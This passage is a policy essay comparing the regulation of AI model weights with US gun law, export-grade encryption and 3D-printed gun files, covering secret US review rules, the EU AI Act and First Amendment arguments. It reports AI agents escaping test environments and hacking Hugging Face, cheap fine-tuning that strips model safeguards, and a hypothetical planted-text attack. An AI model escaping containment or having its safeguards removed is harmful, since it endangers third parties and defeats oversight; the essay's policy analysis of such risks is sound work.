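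"Licensing" fairly describes the position of the few companies with leading closed models, but it overstates the position of the rest of the industry. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably never enter the framework, and publishers of open weights are outside it. Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to giving a president that power without public rules, because an administration could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The administration that acted against Anthropic was already fighting the company in court over a separate Pentagon decision.

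Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to see the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists among them a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

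The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass a published test and some questions might help an attacker. But it could publish the threshold, the procedure and the reasons for a decision without revealing the questions. A Semafor columnist draws a comparison with medicines and cars, whose safety tests are public, but suspects that the government has not yet developed much of a method to keep secret. Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

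### The European Union's powers

The EU's rules come from a public statute, the AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this number before training begins. But the number doesn't reflect what the developer removed, so two models trained with the same amount of computing fall on the same side of the threshold even if one was trained without any hacking data.

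The EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, applies to both open and closed models. It encourages developers who publish weights to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Unlike the American framework, these powers do not depend on a developer's consent.

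The Commission's first big cases may concern the testing itself. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes one of these incidents. OpenAI was testing how well models could hack with some of their refusals switched off. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

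Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption puts tests of the full-strength model beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the law would cover the reduced model but not the most dangerous part of checking it. A proper evaluation has to use the model at full strength, so any rule that requires one should also require the testers to contain the model. A gun examiner takes a similar precaution by firing into a bullet trap, but an AI model, unlike a rifle, might try to escape its containment.

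### Proposals for open-weight models

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, studied open weights and drew on 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its report, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed benchmarks and be ready to act. It also warned that if the government waited, proof of danger might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

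The definition in that report is closer to the gun law than anything in the 2026 framework. It covered large models that showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. That wording avoided the difficulty with "restored", but it didn't define "easily", much as Congress didn't define "readily". The definition came from a Biden executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025.

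Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's own proposals in a July 2026 post. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, Anthropic wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. It also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale copying of models through their answers. It did not ask for a ban on open weights, and it described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

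Critics replied that a rich company can pay for such testing far more easily than a small team that publishes its work for free. Anthropic answered that smaller developers should be exempt and that the duty should depend on capability. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but does not think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. The two criteria can conflict, because a small team that fine-tunes somebody else's powerful model may produce something very dangerous at little cost. An exemption based on the team's size would let it skip testing, while one based only on capability could burden it heavily. Publicly funded testing would ease the problem.

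In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading developers. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would require checks well before a model's release, when the developer can still change the training data. It would also deal with dangers inside the company that a release test would come too late to prevent.

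David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep competitors out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

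Anthropic stands to gain if testing holds back its rivals, but that does not make testing unnecessary. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against rules whose thresholds the leading companies write, and weaker against outside testing and a government power to block releases, which would restrict Anthropic too. Keeping the present framework would not protect small companies from capture either, since it took shape in private meetings with large ones.

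*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers. The lowest tier, for learning, would have open weights and allow anonymous use. Its models would be deliberately weak, and typically small, because students do not need the most capable system to learn how AI works. The middle tier, for research and business, would add registration and monitoring as capability rises. The top tier would give only vetted organisations access to frontier systems, whose weights could not be downloaded.

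The body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. The safety record would include evidence on whether the safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. A system without that evidence would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until the developer supplied the evidence.

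This proposal comes closer than the others to a rule for reduced models, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and tests how long the reduction lasts. Its open tier is far more restrictive than current practice, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify because of its high hacking score. One country's regulator also could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing the weights. The proposal suggests an international body modelled on the one that writes technical standards for the internet, but companies follow those voluntary standards because their products would otherwise not work together. A developer that ignored an access tier would not face that problem.

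### What gun makers have that AI developers lack

A gun maker can read the legal definition of a machine gun before designing a rifle. "Readily restored" is vague, but Congress wrote it and courts have interpreted it in public. An American AI developer faces a classified threshold that the NSA's director can change. The EU's computing threshold is public, but it does not specify how thoroughly a developer must remove a capability. No American or European statute yet defines a model weak enough to publish.

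A gun maker can also get a written ruling on a particular design. ATF keeps too many of these letters private, but the applicant has a document that identifies the sample and gives the agency's position. Anthropic had no equivalent for Fable 5 when the directive arrived. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards from the company's own announcement. A published ruling on each model could state which version the examiners tested, what they tried, how much fine-tuning they did and what would make them reconsider.

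A gun's maker or owner can challenge the government's decision in court. Brown lost his case over the rebuilt M-14, while Vollmer's company won part of its case, and both cases produced written reasons that the public can read. The 2026 executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and Anthropic got its models back through negotiation and a new filter. In the EU, a company can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model, including an open-weight one.

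The US Constitution may require safeguards in any government review of open weights before release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of officials who can forbid publication in advance. They have required film censors, for example, to decide quickly and to go to court for a lasting ban. Under similar rules, reviewers of open weights would have to decide quickly, and the government would have to show a judge why a model was too dangerous to publish.

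## Where do model weights differ from steel, and which rules carry over?

People have often compared AI models with guns, but mostly in passing. They bring up gun control to make a point about openness or regulation, and rarely look at what any gun law requires. Recent comparisons reach opposite conclusions.

### Earlier comparisons

Lee (2025) argued in a short Effective Altruism Forum draft, *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, that governments can track, license and revoke guns, whereas nobody can retract a released model. Lee wanted fingerprints that trace a large model to its developer, national licences for using models above a safety threshold, and filtered internet access instead of downloads.

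Lee is right that the government cannot control model weights once they are published, but contrasting them with guns makes American gun law look stronger than it is. The federal registry omits ordinary semi-automatic rifles, so the government cannot track most of them either.

In *OSD 384*, a newsletter from summer 2026, the gun-rights group Open Source Defense accepts that AI is dangerous but wants it decentralised anyway. The group believes that the good effects of spreading a dangerous technology will solve the bad ones. It thinks the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, expresses this idea better than the First, which protects free speech.

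This argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair weaknesses. It is much weaker for biology, because a model that helps one person design a virus does not give everyone else a vaccine in time. Gun law has not fully followed the principle either, because federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should test open-weight models and ban those that fail. He responds to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns by saying that governments have banned guns anyway, with great benefit to public safety. He also points out that a US ban could apply to the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run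 them.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that a ban would mostly stop law-abiding American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. A ban would probably still reduce everyday misuse, since most people use whatever is convenient. It would do much less against a small group planning one catastrophic attack, because the group needs only one copy of the weights and can run the model on its own computers or abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign suppliers are the hard part and hopes for cooperation with China.

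Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues that bans on AI will fail for the same reasons as bans on guns. It concedes that a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory, but expects computing to become so cheap that people will eventually develop advanced AI at home, as they now print guns. Instead of a ban, it favours keeping AI away from dams and power plants, limiting the resources an AI program can use, and preparing for misuse. These precautions are sensible but take time to put in place. A restriction that delays the spread of a dangerous model by a few years could provide that time, even if it eventually fails.

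None of these writers compares the definitions in a gun law with the ways developers weaken models. The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has received far more attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful because of such differences. If a rule worked for nuclear weapons or guns but would fail for AI, knowing why helps people design a better one.

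### One converted copy is enough

The most important difference between weights and steel is what happens after one person converts a product. To illustrate the size of this difference with invented numbers, suppose that a million people each hold a copy, and that one in every 100,000 would convert it and share the result.

If the product is a rifle, the expected number of converted guns is 1,000,000 × 0.00001, or 10. Only one person can fire each gun at a time, and if police seize one, nine remain.

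If the product is a set of weights, it hardly matters whether ten people publish a converted copy or only one does, because everybody else can download the first. The probability that a given holder does not publish one is 1 − 0.00001. If the holders act independently, the probability that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

After that, anyone can get the converted model. Making conversion harder reduces the share of holders who manage it, but this helps much less with weights than with guns. The table keeps the number of holders at one million and changes only that share.

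| Holders who would convert and share (invented) | Expected converted guns | Chance that someone publishes a converted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A safeguard that stops nine out of ten would-be converters prevents nine out of ten converted guns. With weights, the same safeguard still leaves a 63 percent chance that everyone gets the converted model. To cut that chance to 1 percent, it would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 would-be converters.

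The calculation exaggerates the contrast in some ways. Someone who restores a model for a crime may prefer to keep it secret. Even if it is published, other people have to find the copy, trust it and have computers powerful enough to run it. A person who learns to convert one gun can also convert others or sell conversion devices, so the number of converted guns may be well above ten.

Methods for getting around a hosted model's filter also spread easily, because one user can post a method for everyone else. But the developer can block that method for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

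### Recall and serial numbers

The same episode shows how completely a developer can recall a hosted model. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had to write his newsletter without Fable 5, which he called the "toned-down consumer version" of Anthropic's strongest model. Nobody suspected him of anything. A recall of guns never works so well. The government can order owners to hand in a device, as it did with bump stocks, but it has to rely on their obedience or search for the devices one by one. Weights also do not wear out, whereas guns break and get lost, and police destroy some of those they seize.

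Hosting gives less protection if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, because a customer who can alter the model is more like a gun owner than someone renting a gun at a shooting range. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using only ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The developer can still inspect the examples customers send and close accounts, which it can't do once the weights are public.

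A gun's serial number identifies that particular gun, but a fingerprint in a model's weights usually identifies only the model, because every copy carries the same one. A developer could mark each download differently, but someone with two copies could compare them to look for the marks, and further training might make the marks harder to detect. Gomes expects such marks to help investigators trace a model's output after misuse, but not to prevent the misuse. The number of models also makes tracing hard. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of which users had made by altering other models.

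The chip is the part of AI that most resembles steel. A few factories make chips, and police can seize one without leaving an identical copy behind. Gomes therefore proposes moving some controls from weights to chips, which could keep a verifiable record of the training they run and limit large unapproved jobs.

This would suit training very large models better than restoring small ones. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks needed only two chips, and people can run smaller models on ordinary computers. Many existing chips also lack the necessary features, and recording everything a chip does raises privacy concerns. Smuggling is another problem. Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. Still, the investigators had physical goods and falsified shipping papers to follow, which they wouldn't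 have if someone copied a file.

### Many uses and a moving frontier

A machine gun has few uses, and in 1934 almost nobody outside the police and the army had a good reason to want one. A capable AI model has many more uses, including writing software, translating documents and helping with medical research. In an August 2026 letter, Microsoft and others in the industry called for American open-weight models to spread into every sector of the economy, arguing that such models give people more control over the technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026).

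A restriction on a general-purpose model burdens lawful users more than a restriction on machine guns did. It also meets more opposition, because security companies and biologists want the more capable version for ordinary work. The Act's "solely and exclusively" test for conversion parts would be especially hard to copy for AI models, because the software and much of the text that can restore a dangerous capability also have harmless uses.

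Guns also change slowly. A Thompson submachine gun from the 1920s still fires as fast as it did then, and the 1934 definition of a machine gun still separates it from a semi-automatic rifle. AI models can improve so quickly that, within months, a deliberately weakened model is more dangerous than an earlier full-strength one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than the model it replaced, even though Moonshot had deliberately cut its hacking ability.

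One US rule on model weights has already become outdated. In January 2025, the government announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempting weights that developers had published. It dropped the rule that May. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay with almost the same title as Gomes's, points out that people can now freely download models that exceed what the rule tried to restrict.

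Old models also become cheaper to use. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Registered machine guns, by contrast, have become more expensive since 1986.

A rule for AI should therefore limit how dangerous the public version can be, not merely require it to be weaker than the private one. That limit would need regular review. Defenders may fix the weaknesses that a model can exploit, which would make the limit too strict, or new software tools may let people do more harm with the same model.

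### Gun design files

Digital designs give guns some of the properties of model weights. Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. Its designs include the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number, and a receiver for the AR-15. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so New Jersey decided to regulate the files as well as the guns.

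According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, Defense Distributed had already settled an earlier dispute when New Jersey's attorney general ordered it in 2018 to stop publishing its gun files. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on memory drives for a few months. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed put the files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

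The law therefore changed the behaviour of an identifiable company, but it can do little about people who already have the files and share them privately. A law against publishing dangerous weights would probably have the same strength and weakness.

Defense Distributed sued, arguing among other things that the law violated its freedom of speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code" with no expressive use. The company lost because it had not explained what its files communicate, or even which of them the law restricted.

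The two sides describe the ruling differently. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, presents it as a broad victory in the title of its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* says the court did not hold that all gun design files lack protection. The blog's account is closer to the opinion, which leaves open how a better-prepared case would end.

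In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The latest entry on the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) is New Jersey's opposing brief of November 25, and the justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

The company also complained that the New Jersey law was too vague, because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. Krause disagreed, reasoning that a file either can or cannot do this, and that juries routinely settle such questions of fact. Lawmakers could not simply reuse the phrase for AI, because almost any capable model may be used to cause some harm.

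A gun file is also less dangerous to release than a set of weights with an equally harmful capability, because its user still needs a printer, materials and some skill, and gets only one weapon from each print. Weights are already the finished product, so anyone with suitable computers can run them immediately.

### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies had to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad, while stronger versions stayed under tighter control. This may be the closest precedent for releasing a weakened AI model.

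The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, measured in bits. One common export version used RSA encryption with 512-bit keys. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that officials considered this strong enough for everyday use, but the US government could break it.

The government dropped the restrictions around 2000. Sophos' *Anatomy of a Logjam* (2015) calls them "a silly idea from the start", because companies imported encryption software from places without such limits, which hurt the American software industry. But programmers left support for the weak versions in widely used software, partly so that it would still work with older systems.

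In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK that let attackers exploit these leftovers. More than a third of the websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable. By then, according to Sophos, anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key in 12 hours by renting about $100 worth of computing. Keys of that length had been harder to break in the 1990s because computers were much slower.

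In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe a second flaw, Logjam, which they made public in May 2015. Modern browsers no longer requested export-grade encryption, but an attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message into a request for this weak version. The website then sent weak settings, and the browser accepted them because they looked just like strong ones and the website's digital signature did not cover its choice of version.

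The attacker still had to work out the secret key. Most of the vulnerable websites shared one of two standard 512-bit numbers, and the researchers needed a week of heavy computing for each number. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. As with weights, one attacker's work on a shared product applied to everyone who used it. The flaw affected 8.4 percent of the encrypted websites among the million most popular domains.

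In the talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) concluded that the export rules had directly harmed people who used modern encryption. The rules targeted foreigners in the 1990s, but they exposed web users everywhere to attack fifteen years after the government dropped them.

This harm is less likely with AI. Export-grade encryption left its users less protected, but a company with an old copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its server is not exposed in the same way, because the reduced model lacks a means of attack. The danger is greater for security teams, which need a strong model for defence. In principle, an attacker could imitate the Logjam attack by planting suspicious text in a company's files, so that a filter moves the company's security work to a weaker model.

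Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) applies the old term "export-grade" to the order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The article predicts that different countries could receive stronger or weaker versions of the same American AI system. If the developer hosted these versions, it could retire a weak one completely, which software makers could not do in the 1990s.

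But foreign customers could again turn to other suppliers. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024. By 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models there. An American rule that weakened only American models would not affect the Chinese ones.

### Can a product become too popular to ban?

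The US Constitution limits how governments can regulate both guns and model weights, but through different amendments. On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about AR-15 bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. The question in *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026) is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess "AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles".

*Supreme Court asks* (Bragg, 2026) reports that much of the argument concerned whether a weapon can become too widely owned to ban. Peter Patterson, for the challengers, argued that the Second Amendment protects the rifles at issue because Americans commonly use them for purposes including self-defence. Several justices questioned whether popularity alone could settle the matter. Elizabeth Prelogar, defending the bans, said the rifles have a longer range than semi-automatic handguns and cause more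 severe wounds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked her how a state could ban the rifles when *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) had upheld a right to keep a handgun at home.

CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described the justices as closely divided, while ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) said the challengers would probably win. The Court should decide by summer 2027. Kris Brown, the president of the gun-control group Brady, told Bragg that a narrow ruling might protect only AR-15s because of their popularity, while a broad one could also threaten limits on magazines.

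The outcome of a common-use test would partly depend on earlier laws. Semi-automatic rifles are common and machine guns rare partly because Congress restricted machine guns in 1934 and 1986. The test would then protect a product that legislators had once permitted, even if they later learned it was more dangerous than they had thought.

AI regulators could face the political version of this problem even if the Second Amendment never applies to models, because a government will find it very hard to withdraw a weakened model once millions of people and businesses depend on it. The amendment protects a right to "keep and bear Arms", and a judge would have to read that phrase very broadly to cover a program that mostly drafts letters and writes software.

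### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment is the more likely obstacle to controls on weights. The main precedents come from lawsuits over the same encryption rules that produced the export-grade software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government required a licence. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code, the text programmers write and read, to express ideas to one another. The court expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs. Many people still cite the decision for the slogan "code is speech", but it is not binding because the court withdrew it for a rehearing that never took place.

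Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are much more like object code than source code. They consist of billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something. Supporters of First Amendment protection reply that researchers learn from weights. Rozenshtein answers with law professor Orin Kerr's point that taking a padlock apart is an excellent way to learn how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

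Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as a ban on a video game would violate the rights of its players. But most people use AI on a company's computers and never need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights as a political protest, though the government could still win.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite position for models trained on language. He regards their weights as data that represent a huge collection of speech, which developers carefully select and arrange. The Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech, even when they use algorithms to do it. Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read the raw numbers, since nobody can read the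 raw contents of a compact disc either.

The comparison with a compact disc is the weakest part of this argument. A disc player turns the markings back into the song the musician recorded, whereas a model produces new text in response to each request, and much of it expresses nothing the developer chose to say. Paradis's argument applies better to a law that targets the views in a model's training data than to one that only limits a model's ability to break into computers.

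Krause's opinion in the gun-file case provides a test for deciding between them. She told courts to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Most of these factors count against protecting weights, because people mainly use weights to instruct a computer. But a scientist who publishes a small model for colleagues to study would have a stronger claim to protection than a company that publishes a commercial product. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only a few states, and the Supreme Court may still replace its test.

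Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Like Vagle, they would still build free-speech safeguards into any licensing law, and they add that the law should set clear standards for approval.

A court would review such a law more strictly if it restricted particular subjects, such as instructions for making weapons. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For a content-neutral law, it would only have to show a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect national security to satisfy even the stricter test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

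A government may therefore have more freedom to regulate weights than guns. In a free speech case, it can argue that the danger is serious enough to justify the rule, whereas under *Bruen* it must find a historical tradition of similar gun laws, however strong its evidence of harm. Neither amendment restrains a foreign developer or helps an American regulator stop one.

### The Act's rules applied to AI models

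The National Firearms Act's rules on how a gun is built are most useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't control a model after releasing it. The rules on who can have a gun are more useful for hosted models, because the developer can identify users and cut them off. The table also covers the 1986 ban that closed the civilian register.

| Rule | Works for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger test: more than one shot per pull | Neither | Dangerous capabilities come in degrees, and no single event shows that a model has crossed the line. A test score can replace the count of shots, but someone has to choose the pass mark and keep revising it. |
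| "Designed to shoot" | Open-weight models | It would catch a model that learned a dangerous capability and only had it suppressed. Examiners would need the training records, because they cannot see the design in the weights. For hosted models it is too strict, since a filter can block a capability that the weights still contain. |
| "Readily restored" | Open-weight models, with new wording | Restoration cost is what matters most once the weights are public. The rule should name a budget and a level of skill, and cover capabilities that a model never had but could easily learn. Users of a hosted model can usually attack only the filter, which the developer can repair. |
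| Parts rule: a conversion device counts as a machine gun | Open-weight models, in part | Websites could remove add-on weights that serve only to restore a blocked capability. The rule could not reach ordinary text and fine-tuning software, which have many lawful uses. Users of a hosted model normally have no way to attach a part. |
| Register of owners | Hosted models | A developer can check each approved user of the fuller version, record what they do and end their access. A register of downloaded weights would be out of date as soon as one holder made a copy. |
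| Closed register: no new machine guns for civilians | Neither | Nobody can freeze the number of copies of published weights. A developer could freeze the list of people who may use a hosted model, but newer public models would soon overtake it. |
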